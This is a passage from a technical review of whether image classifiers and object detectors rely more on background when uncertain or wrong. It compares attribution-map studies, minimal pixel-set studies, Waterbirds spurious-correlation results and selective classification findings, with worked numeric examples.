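| 0.64–0.73 | 427 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 13 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.73–0.82 | 664 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.82–0.91 | 1,743 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 308 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.91–1.00 | 1,322 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 2,269 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

For YOLO, the share of the set outside the box falls from 47% in the lowest bin to 6% in the highest, mostly below a confidence of about 0.5. With 194 detections in the lowest bin and 1,322 in the highest, chance is not a plausible explanation. RT-DETR shows a larger but less regular change, with 84% of its detections in the top bin and fewer than 20 in several of the others. The Faster R-CNN results are of little use here because 554 of its 561 binned detections are in the top bin. The paper also gives the size of the Faster R-CNN sample as 530 in one place and 590 in another.

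The rank correlation between confidence and FIN was 0.30 for YOLO, 0.27 for RT-DETR and 0.11 for Faster R-CNN. These values are modest, partly because most detections fall in the high-confidence bins, where FIN hardly changes from one bin to the next. The correlations between confidence and Dice were slightly negative, at −0.12, −0.12 and −0.18 respectively.

Sets often crossed the edge of the box even when the detector was confident. For YOLO, 62% of the sets were not fully inside the box, compared with 63% for RT-DETR and 75% for Faster R-CNN. Navaratnarajah and colleagues' breakdown by confidence implies that YOLO's figure falls from 87% at confidences between 0.25 and 0.40 to 55% at confidences above 0.85. But a set counts as not fully inside if even one pixel crosses the edge. Across all YOLO detections, an average of 86% of the set was inside the box.

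Surprisingly, in the same breakdown, about 150 of RT-DETR's detections with confidence above 0.85 had a set entirely outside the box, compared with about five of YOLO's. If the search worked properly, RT-DETR could reproduce those detections without any pixels from inside the box, which would mean it used context heavily at high confidence.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that detectors rely partly on context. By contrast, *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) concludes that another detector, EfficientDet-D4, uses the background too little. It applied integrated gradients to 1,000 pictures and found that, for most classes, most of the attribution came from inside the box. The measurements don't conflict, since Navaratnarajah and colleagues' figure of 86% is also a majority. The two papers differ mainly in how much background use they consider normal.

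### Why the fraction inside the box can rise

Navaratnarajah and colleagues read the flat Dice values as a sign that reliance on context persists at high confidence. Dice is a poor measure of that, because it also falls when the box is much larger than the set. If a set of 100 pixels has 60 inside a box of 200 pixels, FIN is 0.60 and Dice is 120/300, or 0.40. If another set of 100 pixels has 90 inside a box of 1,000 pixels, FIN rises to 0.90 but Dice drops to 180/1,100, or 0.16. Even if all 100 pixels were inside the larger box, Dice would be only 0.18.

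Together, the two measures give the ratio of the box's size to the set's, which is 2 × FIN / Dice − 1. Applying this formula to the averages in the table gives only approximate ratios. The box is about 2.3 times the size of the set in YOLO's lowest bin and 5.7 times in its highest. For RT-DETR, the ratio rises from about 3.5 to 10.3. So confident detections have larger boxes, need fewer pixels, or both.

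If the boxes are larger, FIN could rise for purely geometric reasons. If every set filled a square box and extended 10 pixels beyond it on each side, FIN would be 0.44 for a box 40 pixels wide and 0.83 for one 200 pixels wide, even though the detector would be using the same margin in both cases. The comparisons between confidence and FIN aren't adjusted for box size, so we can't tell how much of the trend comes from box size.

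Box size is unlikely to explain the whole pattern through chance overlap alone, though. If ReX's pixels were scattered at random, the fraction outside the box would equal the background's share of the picture. Dividing the observed fraction by that share, as in the earlier area correction, gives at least 0.47 in YOLO's lowest-confidence bin. The highest-confidence bin would match that only if its boxes covered about 87% of the picture on average.

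Object size can also affect how much a network uses the background. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on objects of different sizes placed in different scenes. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a small stick insect in an outdoor scene "whiptail", a kind of lizard, and the Grad-CAM map suggested that it had used cues from the background. When the object was larger, the network ignored such cues. Grad-CAM spills over the edges of small objects, so the map is weaker evidence than the wrong label. If small objects cause both low confidence and greater background use, then classifiers do rely more on the background when they are uncertain, and object size is the reason. Comparing objects of equal size would show whether confidence makes any further difference.

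Another explanation is the detector's confidence cutoff. Detectors discard boxes below a cutoff, which seems to have been about 0.25 in this study. A detection at 0.27 is discarded if masking lowers its confidence even slightly, so its set has to keep nearly all the pixels that support it, including any in the background. A detection at 0.93 can lose much more confidence, so its set can leave out more of these pixels. Suppose a detector adds up its evidence and reports a dog when the total reaches 1.0, and the park around the dog contributes 0.4. If a clear dog contributes 3.0, the set can leave out the park. If a distant dog contributes only 0.7, the set must include some of the park. FIN therefore rises with confidence in this example, even though the park contributes the same amount in both pictures and there is no fallback.

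The boxes may be less accurate when confidence is low. If a detector has low confidence and draws its box around only the front half of a bus, the pixels on the back half are counted as background even though they belong to the bus. Comparing the sets with outlines drawn by people would avoid this problem.

The study also doesn't separate correct detections from wrong ones, so its result covers low-confidence detections in general, many of which may be correct, while the original suspicion is about low-confidence mistakes. Still, it is the best direct evidence available that background use and confidence are related within a single network, and for YOLO the relation is strong. The result is consistent with the share claim but doesn't test fallback.

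### Dividing a classifier's logits between object and background

For many image classifiers, researchers can split the logits themselves between regions of the picture. These networks end with a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region. Global average pooling averages those lists into one, and a linear layer turns the result into logits. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that the order of these two steps doesn't matter. Applying the linear layer to each cell i gives a set of local logits, z_i, and their average over all N cells equals the logits for the whole picture:

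z = (1/N) Σ_i z_i

The same holds for the logit margin between two classes, so we can add up the contributions from object cells and background cells exactly. This also shows how pooling could make the share claim true. Suppose a two-class classifier averages over a grid of 49 cells, and its linear layer applies the same weights to every cell. Each object cell has a margin of 6 and each background cell has a margin of 0.2. If the object covers 9 cells, the average margin is 1.27, the confidence is 0.78 and the background provides 13% of the margin. If the object covers only 2 cells, the average margin falls to 0.44, the confidence falls to 0.61 and the background's share rises to 44%.

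Some errors on difficult photographs do look like this kind of dilution. On ImageNet-A, the collection of naturally difficult photographs, the network MaxViT labelled only 23.3% of the pictures correctly, but the correct class came first in at least one cell in 56.9% of all the pictures. For EfficientNet, the figures were 3.8% and 30.6%. The higher figures overstate how often averaging diluted good evidence, because with 49 cells, one can easily be right by chance.

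Karjauv measured the percentage of ImageNet pictures in which at least one background cell predicted the picture's correct class, first with the object visible and then with the box around it covered. The study did not group pictures by confidence.

| Network | Object visible | Object hidden | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | −30.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | −5.8 |
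| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | −20.5 |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | −53.4 |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | −52.4 |

The first three are convolutional networks. Swin is a transformer, and MaxViT combines convolutions with a transformer's attention. In Swin and MaxViT, the background cells predicted the correct class in about nine pictures out of ten, but in most of those pictures they stopped doing so when the object disappeared. Karjauv attributes this to the mixing of information between patches described earlier. That mixing would make a transformer's background share misleading, even though its cells add up exactly to the logits. The error could also vary with confidence. More information may spread into the surrounding cells from a clear object than from a faint one, which would inflate the background share of confident predictions and hide any tendency for uncertain predictions to rely more on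 the background.

Some background evidence remains when the object is hidden, and for a few classes it remains in nearly every picture. With the ball covered, background cells in MaxViT still predicted "basketball" in 98% of the basketball pictures. Karjauv inspected such predictions and linked them to the players and the court. The figure was also 98% for "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, where the cue seems to be the uniform.

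Karjauv also tried to remove background predictions by discarding cells with low scores, and tested four scores, including the largest softmax output and an entropy-based score. None separated object from background cleanly. The clearest example for ConvNeXt used a score that measures how closely a cell's logits resemble those of typical object cells. At one threshold, it reduced the proportion of pictures with a correct-class prediction in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the object cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. For Swin, a similar score reduced the background figure only from 89.2% to 85.7%, while accuracy on the object cells fell from 75.2% to 70.7%.

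Filtering by confidence removes some weak background predictions but leaves the confident ones. However, the scores belong to single cells, and a picture with several confident background cells can still have low confidence overall if those cells disagree with the object. We therefore can't tell from this result which confidence bins the affected pictures would fall into.

Karjauv also found that, for some classes, hiding the object made ResNet-50's background cells predict the correct class more often, which can look like fallback. The proportion of pictures with such a prediction rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 32.7% to 55.1% for the tench, a fish.

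A check on one photograph of a garden spider suggests a different cause. With the spider visible, the cells on its web predicted "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a solid patch, some of them switched to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the cells predicted "spider web" again. Adding the same patch to this edited picture made some cells switch to "garden spider", and changing the patch's colour made no difference. In this photograph, then, the patch caused the switch, not the spider's absence. Nobody has repeated the check on the jacamars or the tench, so we don't know whether their increases have the same cause.

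### Hesitant errors in a pollen classifier

One small case combines a classifier's errors, their confidence and attribution maps. In *Comparative Analysis of Methods for Improving the Classification Accuracy*, Mukhamadiyev, Safarov and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify pollen grains from 20 kinds of plant in microscope pictures. The hardest to identify was *Ceratonia*, the carob tree. They trained a classification version of YOLO five times with different random seeds, then examined the six of the 37 carob pictures in the test set that it got wrong in at least four runs.

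Two of the six misclassified images showed deformed or folded grains, and two showed grains with a rounded outline that resembled grape pollen. The other two were poorly cropped and contained neighbouring or overlapping grains. These two errors had the lowest confidence, between 0.56 and 0.61. Grad-CAM maps for the six errors tended to be more diffuse than usual and sometimes reached the background or the edge of the picture.

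This is roughly what the share claim predicts, but some correctly classified pictures had similar activity at the edge. The maps also came from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and Mukhamadiyev and colleagues present them as qualitative illustrations. In the two least confident errors, part of the "background" was other pollen. A network that responds to a second grain may be unable to determine which grain to label, which is different from using the slide behind the grain to classify it.

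They attribute the carob errors mainly to a shortage of varied training examples. The training set had only 26 original carob pictures, which they expanded to 716 by rotating, shifting and otherwise altering them. When they started from 10 originals and again expanded them to 716, the F1-score for carob, which combines the rate of missed grains with the rate of false alarms, fell from 0.878 to 0.778. This experiment concerns carob pollen in general and can't explain the two low-confidence errors individually, but it gives a tested cause for the difficulty with carob that doesn't involve the background.

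## Whether wrong predictions use the background more than correct ones

Several studies compare a classifier's wrong predictions with its correct ones, which is easier than comparing predictions grouped by confidence. These studies provide only indirect evidence about low-confidence mistakes, because wrong predictions also tend to have lower confidence and to come from harder pictures.

### The background share of wrong predictions

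Adhikari and Mopuri made the most direct comparison. They applied Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer, to the two ResNet-50 networks described earlier, a ResNet-101, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. However, they report separate results for right and wrong predictions only for the standard ResNet-50. They computed each attribution map for the class that the network ranked first, whether or not it was correct.

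The researchers used 3,602 pictures from ImageNet-9 and 10,149 from ImageNet-CS, a collection they built, all with more than 30% background. ImageNet-9 groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and includes versions of each picture with its original background, a black background, or a background from another picture of the same class, the next class or a random class. ImageNet-CS keeps the original background but degrades it with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation.

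The average background share was "approximately 20%" higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones on ImageNet-9, and 10% higher on ImageNet-CS. Adhikari and Mopuri don't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Suppose correct predictions have a share of 0.35, which fits the values below 0.40 that they found for this network under Score-CAM. Wrong predictions would then have a share of 0.55 if the increase is 20 points, but only 0.42 if it is a relative 20%. If some errors had all their attribution on the background and the rest looked like correct predictions, the first group would have to make up about 31% of errors to produce the 20-point increase, but only about 11% to produce the relative one.

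The scoring on ImageNet-9 probably enlarges the difference, because a network that confuses two breeds of dog is still marked correct. This presumably explains most of the gap between the network's 95.9% accuracy on the unaltered pictures and the 76.1% that Carter and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on all thousand classes. The scoring therefore removes many confusions between similar classes, and the errors that remain are more likely to come from the background. ImageNet-CS draws on 919 of the original classes, so it may keep more of those confusions, which could be one reason its difference is smaller.

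The swapped backgrounds have a similar effect. With backgrounds from the next class, accuracy fell to 82.1%, so errors would have risen from about 150 to about 645 in 3,602 pictures. If a network labels a fish "bird" because its background came from a bird photograph, a good map of the "bird" prediction should highlight that background. Such errors show that backgrounds can mislead the network, but they are much less common in unedited photographs.

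Another reason for caution is that the share of about 30% that Adhikari and Mopuri found with black backgrounds also appeared when they replaced the background with noise or average values. They suspect that the methods assign importance to suppressor variables. If this unwarranted importance were the same for wrong and correct predictions, it would cancel out in the comparison. It would not cancel out if wrong predictions tended to involve thin or ragged objects, because coarse maps place more of their score outside such outlines. Object size is a less likely cause, since the uncorrected share was similar for large and small objects.

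A Grad-CAM map can also miss background use. In one example, which shows a sofa beside a lake, ResNet-50 predicted labels for the setting, a lakeside and a coast, but the map for its top prediction highlighted the sofa. This wrong prediction would lower the average background share measured for wrong predictions, even though its label names the background.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains networks so that their attribution falls on annotated objects. It reports accuracy among pictures whose attribution overlaps the object, rather than comparing attribution between correct and wrong predictions, and warns that the result is an association and doesn't prove that the network relied on the object. By the same reasoning, a higher background share among errors doesn't prove that the background caused them.

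### How many errors the background explains

An average can't show whether most errors involve a little more background or a few involve a lot more. *Concept Regions Matter* categorizes each error separately. It studies CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, which classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. The paper's attribution method, CCI, groups patches of the picture into seven clusters with similar content. It then blocks the network from using one cluster at a time and measures how far the match with the predicted class name falls.

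The paper compares the resulting map with masks of the foreground and background, and labels each error by the overlap. It counts 9.1% of CLIP's ImageNet errors as background-driven. In 46.6% of the errors, the map lay on the foreground and the predicted class looked similar to the correct one, as when CLIP classified a chimpanzee as a siamang, a kind of gibbon. The paper used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to determine which classes were similar.

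In the remaining 44.3% of errors, the map lay on the foreground but the classes were not similar. In some of these, the network responded to a second object, such as a bucket, instead of the labelled one. The paper's foreground masks include such objects by design, but this report counts everything outside the object to be named as background, which would include the bucket. If we accept the paper's other classifications, the background could therefore drive anywhere from 9.1% to about 53% of errors.

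The overlap measure may also favour the foreground. It divides the area that the map and the mask share by the total area they cover together, so a large mask lowers the score. Suppose the object fills 20% of a picture and the map highlights a region of the same size, 60% of which is background. The overlap is 8/32, or 0.25, with the object and 12/88, or 0.14, with the background. If the larger overlap decides the label, a wrong prediction with this map counts as foreground-driven even though most of the highlighted region is background.

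The paper also applied the method to CounterAnimals, which was designed to test whether CLIP depends on typical backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the "easy" pictures and 46.6% of the "hard" pictures, which have less typical backgrounds. The background-driven proportion was nearly the same in both sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%. The paper therefore questions the assumption that backgrounds explain the drop in accuracy, and points to differences in pose, viewpoint and scale between the sets.

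That conclusion doesn't account for errors that occur because a helpful background is missing. CLIP might mistake a polar bear on grass for a white dog because snow usually helps it recognize polar bears. A map of the "dog" prediction would highlight the animal, so the paper would count the error as foreground-driven, even though CLIP would have labeled the same bear correctly on snow. A map of the wrong label can show only what supported that label, so it can't reveal the support that the right label lost.

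These percentages cover only errors, so we can't use them to tell whether correct predictions use the background less. Some correct predictions do use it. CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by relying on the surrounding water. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* does show a difference for pictures of cars in water, where the map highlights the car when CLIP is right and the water and sky when it answers "ship". These pictures were chosen from classes on which CLIP does poorly, so they illustrate one kind of error but don't show how common it is.

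### Why studies of pixel sets disagree

Minimal sufficient pixel sets seem to offer another way to compare right and wrong predictions, but the two main studies found opposite results. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for wrong predictions in all 15 networks, while Carter and colleagues found smaller ones. The table gives Kelly and colleagues' average set sizes, as percentages of the picture, for one network from each of their five families.

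| Network | Correct | Wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 7.5% | 12.2% | 4.7 |
| EVA Giant | 5.2% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| Inception V3 | 23.1% | 27.1% | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152 (A2) | 13.6% | 18.7% | 5.1 |
| ViT Large | 9.8% | 11.1% | 1.3 |

The size of the sets depends more on the network than on whether the prediction is right. Inception V3's sets for correct predictions are more than three times as large as EVA Giant's sets for wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues fitted a statistical model to allow for differences between networks and estimated that a wrong prediction adds 2.6% to the size of the set, with a standard error of 0.4%. These figures must be percentage points, since the 15 separate differences average 2.5 points. They call the effect small and doubt it matters much in practice.

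Agreement among the 15 networks is also weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because they all classified the same 500 labelled pictures and probably failed on many of the same ones. A few difficult pictures could therefore affect every average. Kelly and colleagues found a similar increase, 3.3%, on a second dataset, Caltech-256, but they used only 50 of its pictures, and the accuracies they report imply about 37 errors from all 15 networks combined.

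The paper acknowledges that some of the "wrong" predictions may not be real mistakes. One picture is officially labeled "home theater", but two ConvNeXt networks called it "television". An EVA network gave the official label using almost the same pixels as one of the ConvNeXts, so those two networks differed mainly in the name they chose.

At a threshold of 0.99, Carter and colleagues' comparison includes only wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.99, because a prediction below the threshold has no sufficient subset. Kelly and colleagues included all wrong predictions, regardless of confidence.

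An example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "dog" and "cat", and adds up evidence from patches. For a blank picture, the "cat" logit is 2 higher than the "dog" logit. The classifier labels three pictures "dog", but only the first contains a dog. The table shows how many patches of each picture the classifier needs to rank "dog" first, as in ReX, and how many it needs to reach a confidence of 0.9.

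| Picture | Evidence for "dog" | Confidence | Patches to come first | Patches to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 20 patches worth 0.5 each | above 0.99 | 5 | 9 |
| Confident error | 6 patches worth 1 each | 0.98 | 3 | 5 |
| Hesitant error | 12 patches worth 0.25 each | 0.73 | 9 | excluded |

With the same classifier and pictures, the two rules give opposite results. Under the first rule, the two errors need 6 patches on average and the correct prediction needs 5, so errors have the larger sets. The second rule excludes the hesitant error. The remaining error needs 5 patches and the correct prediction needs 9, so the error has the smaller set.

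This is only a possible explanation, because neither study applied the other's rule to its own pictures. It also doesn't easily explain why Carter and colleagues' result held at lower thresholds, where fewer low-confidence errors drop out. The studies also used different networks and very different pictures. The colour of the masked area is unlikely to be responsible, because both studies set hidden pixels to zero after standardising the picture, which is roughly the average colour.

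### Whether lower confidence should enlarge the sets

Lower confidence should make the sets for errors larger, since the search can mask fewer pixels before confidence falls below the threshold. Carter and colleagues conclude that lower confidence can't explain why those sets were smaller.

This assumes that masking pixels lowers confidence, but their own results show that it often raises it. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence of their three networks was higher on the best 5% of pixels than on the full image, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012. The search evidently removes pixels that count against the predicted class. When a network is wrong, some of those pixels are probably on the object itself. Masking a cat's ears could make the network more confident in "dog", and a few of the remaining pixels might then be enough to reach the threshold.

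A low-confidence error can therefore need very few pixels if the evidence conflicts, but it needs many if the evidence is merely weak, as it is for the one in the table. So lower confidence among errors doesn't predict whether their pixel sets should be larger or smaller. Kelly and colleagues plan to study how confidence affects set size.

Calibration affects the two rules differently. Carter and colleagues recalibrated one network of each type by temperature scaling. For VGG16, the number of CIFAR-10 test pictures classified with at least 0.99 confidence fell from 9,048 to 23, and the average set grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the picture. For a ResNet-18, the number fell from 8,596 to 5,934, and the average set grew from 2.5% to 3.5%. ReX's sets would not change, because temperature scaling doesn't affect which class scores highest.

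The mix of predicted classes could also produce a difference in set size between correct and wrong predictions. In Inception v3, the average set of pixels for reaching 0.9 confidence covered 40.0% of the picture for "English foxhound" but only 1.1% for "bearskin". If a network wrongly predicts some classes more often than others, its errors will have a different average set size even if it uses pixels the same way when it is right or wrong. Comparing correct and wrong predictions of the same class would remove this problem.

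Even without these problems, we couldn't learn from either result whether networks use the background more when they are wrong, because the size of a set doesn't show where it is. Kelly and colleagues show a picture of a grey fox that all their best networks labelled "hyena". The sets lay on the middle and rear of the animal's body and left out its tail, whose black stripe and tip help people to identify the species. Nothing in these sets suggests that the background played a part in the error. A small set also doesn't guarantee that a network used the object, since bearskin, the class with the smallest sets, is one of the classes that could be identified from Karjauv's background cells in nearly every picture.

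### What networks can learn from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues nevertheless interpret the small sets as a sign that errors depend on less meaningful parts of the picture. They asked four people to classify CIFAR-10 pictures with some of the pixels masked. Average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. The test shows that people need more pixels than the networks do. But it used only pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 0.99 confidence, so it doesn't show whether the pixels behind wrong predictions are less meaningful than those behind correct ones.

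Carter and colleagues also tested whether the pixels that support one network's predictions are useful to other networks. They kept the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that best supported a trained network's prediction, masked the rest, and trained new networks on the masked images. The new ResNet-18 networks reached 95.0% accuracy on test images masked in the same way, compared with 95.2% for networks given full images. On ImageNet, new Inception v3 networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images. They conclude that these sparse patterns are real statistical signals in the datasets.

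Their other results suggest that the choice of pixels reveals part of the answer. New ResNet-20 networks reached 94.9% accuracy when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet-18, but only 92.5% when trained on full pictures. VGG16 showed the same pattern, with 94.9% on the ResNet-18's pixels and 93.7% on full pictures. A likely explanation is that the ResNet-18 chose pixels that supported its own label, and the new networks learned to recover that label from which pixels remained.

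Carter and colleagues don't consider this possibility, but their experiment suggests a way to test it. If the new networks recover the first network's labels, they should repeat most of its mistakes, including mistakes that networks trained on full pictures rarely make.

Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal a label in this way, but networks trained on a random 5% of each image's pixels still reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. With a random 10% on ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5%. Scattered pixels give a rough impression of the whole scene, including its colours, so this accuracy may come from the object, the background or both. The experiment supports the claim that networks can classify images from very few pixels, but it gives no reason to think that the pixels behind their errors are more likely to be background.

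### Different maps of the same errors

The methods disagree about individual errors on Waterbirds, which makes us less confident in any one of them. The average background figure for CLIP's misclassified pictures was 0.164 under CCI and 0.042 under TextSpan. In the supplement's examples, TextSpan's maps stay on the bird, while CCI's spread into the scene behind it. Part of the reason may be that CCI measures what happens when the network loses access to a region, while TextSpan breaks down the network's final representation of the picture.

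The preference for the higher figure in *Concept Regions Matter* has some justification, because Waterbirds was designed to mislead classifiers with backgrounds. But a method that spread its score across the whole image would also produce a high figure. The same average for correct predictions would help settle this. If CCI gave the background a similar score in correct predictions, its result for the errors would do little to explain why CLIP failed.

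A study of tyre inspection shows the same disagreement within single images. In *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention*, Saleh, Konyar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find air bubbles between the rubber layers of tyres. The 1,162 images show how the tyre's surface deforms under stress. The network averaged 96.2% accuracy, and the researchers examined four of its errors with both Grad-CAM and SHAP.

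In two of the errors, the network missed a very small bubble. SHAP highlighted the bubble in the first, but mainly highlighted noise in the upper-left corner in the second. Grad-CAM gave broad maps dominated by the image borders in both. In the other two errors, the network predicted a bubble where there was none. SHAP highlighted a dark spot at the lower edge of each image, while Grad-CAM showed little activity across most of the image. For the first missed bubble, a background share computed from Grad-CAM would suggest that the network missed it because it was responding to the borders, while SHAP would suggest that the network responded to the bubble, but too weakly to change the answer.

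Background is hard to define in this task, because a "no bubble" answer doesn't refer to any object and every part of the tyre is relevant evidence. The dark spots, however, resembled bubbles, so the network may have mistaken one structure for another, much as CLIP mistook a chimpanzee for a siamang.

Saleh and colleagues state in their summary that the network relies on relevant regions "rather than background artefacts". The four errors they report don't support such a general claim, because SHAP attributed one mainly to noise in a corner. They judged all the maps by eye, without expert outlines of the bubbles, and did not mask the highlighted regions to see whether the prediction changed. They timed SHAP using a single sample and two reference images. If they made the maps with the same settings, some of the disagreement with Grad-CAM could be random error in the SHAP estimates.

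## Errors that are both confident and caused by the background

If a background cue predicts one class almost perfectly in the training images, a network can learn to treat it as strong evidence, and the resulting errors would fall in the highest confidence bins. Anyone who checked only low-confidence errors would miss them.

Which hypothesis holds depends partly on whether the object and the background favour the same class. In the earlier moth example, both favoured the wrong label, so confidence fell as the moth shrank. Suppose instead that a landbird is in front of water. The water adds 3 to the classifier's logit margin for "waterbird", and the bird subtracts an amount that depends on how visible it is. If the bird is clear and subtracts 4, the classifier labels it correctly with a confidence of 0.73. If the bird subtracts only 2.5, the classifier labels it "waterbird" with a confidence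 of 0.62. If the bird is barely visible and subtracts 0.5, confidence in the wrong label rises to 0.92. When the object and the background conflict, weaker evidence from the object makes the error more confident, even though the classifier gives the background the same weight throughout.

### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers often study this conflict with Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It places birds from one photograph collection on land or water scenes from another, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training counts in the table come from *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reducing reliance on such cues, and the test counts come from *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026).

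| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures.

Confidence looks reliable when the test pictures have the same mix of matched and mismatched backgrounds as the training pictures. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reports an accuracy of 96.8% and a calibration error of 3.4% for ordinary softmax confidence in this setting. Keeping only the most confident 90% of predictions raised accuracy to 99.1%. But only 5% of the pictures have mismatched backgrounds, so these averages could look good even if all the errors were on those pictures.

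Backgrounds can also produce confident answers when there is no bird at all. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested whether classifiers could reject such scenes, using a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures. When land and water were equally common behind both kinds of bird in training, the classifiers accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes. When 90% of the training pictures showed a bird on its matching background, they accepted 74.4%. The link between background and label added about 15 percentage points, but the classifiers accepted most of the empty scenes even without it.

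Some confident errors on Waterbirds may be due to wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds. If a network confidently classifies one of these birds as a landbird when it appears on land, the network is right, but its answer counts as the kind of error that the rival hypothesis predicts.

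### Accepting only confident predictions

Selective classification aims to avoid errors by letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The classifier's coverage is the proportion of images it still answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) warned early on that selective classification can fail when classifiers rely on spurious cues.

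For two classes, they measured confidence as c = ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. This is half the logit margin, so it is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0.88. They then gave c a minus sign when the prediction was wrong. If F(τ) is the proportion of a group's pictures with a signed confidence of at most τ, the accuracy on the pictures that pass a threshold τ is:

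A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator is the proportion of confident correct predictions, and the denominator adds the confident errors.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of signed confidence, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in groups that the classifier usually gets right and lowers it in groups that it usually gets wrong. For example, suppose the signed confidences in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 1, the classifier is right on 84% of the group with no threshold and on 96% of the pictures that pass a threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

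The researchers tested standard networks on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. A stricter confidence threshold raised average accuracy on all five. On CelebA, however, it lowered accuracy for the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention. This is the clearest case in the paper, but gender isn't a background cue.

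On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose and then fell as the confidence threshold became stricter. The network classified more than half of that group correctly, but its signed confidence had a longer tail on the side of the errors, with a skewness of −0.30. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had "disproportionately many confident but incorrect examples" across their datasets. On Waterbirds, a mild threshold removes more errors than correct answers, but some errors on images with mismatched backgrounds are confident enough to pass a strict one.

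They also trained networks with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The worst group's distribution of signed confidence became much more like the average, and stricter thresholds consistently raised that group's accuracy. This suggests that the excess of confident errors came from training rather than from birds that are hard to recognise. The result doesn't isolate the background as the cause, because the mismatched groups in Waterbirds are also the rarest, and group DRO gives rare groups more weight.

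### How confidence is distributed when the model has not trained on the shortcut

Sahoo and colleagues repeated this kind of test with two versions of CLIP and with SigLIP, a similar model. They did not train the models on Waterbirds, so any link between birds and backgrounds came from the models' original training data. They classified each picture twice, once using the names of 200 bird species and combining the scores into two classes, and once using only the words "waterbird" and "landbird".

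The table shows the error rate in the worst group when the confidence threshold is set to accept about 90%, 80% or 70% of pictures. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, shows the share of all the model's errors that were among its most confident predictions, roughly the top 70%. If confidence had no relation to correctness, that share would be about 70%.

| Text and model | Worst-group error at 90% | At 80% | At 70% | Errors in the top 70% |
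|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species, OpenAI CLIP | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% | 31% |
| Species, LAION CLIP | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 26% |
| Species, SigLIP | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Plain, OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Plain, LAION CLIP | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 63% |
| Plain, SigLIP | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 38% |

Stricter thresholds reduced the worst group's error rate for all three models with species names but increased it with the plain words, though only slightly for SigLIP. This fits the result Jones and colleagues proved, since the worst-group error rate is above 50% in every plain-word row and well below 50% in every species row. The pictures and models are the same, so whether a model makes errors with low or high confidence can depend on the wording of the class names. A likely reason is that "waterbird" describes a setting as well as a bird, while a species name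 directs the comparison toward features such as plumage.

Mismatched backgrounds did tend to lower confidence. With species names, a random matched picture had a larger logit margin than a random mismatched one 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Among correct predictions, the range was still 67% to 72%, so the difference isn't only due to the models making more errors on mismatched pictures. At a target coverage of 80%, the models answered only 60% to 67% of the pictures in the group with the lowest coverage.

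This doesn't contradict the finding about confident errors. In the example at the start of this section, a landbird worth 4 has a margin of only 1 on water, but would have a margin of 7 on land if land added as much as water does. A conflicting background lowers confidence when the classifier recognises the bird well, but can still cause a confident error when it barely recognises the bird. The average margin on mismatched pictures therefore doesn't show how confident the errors are.

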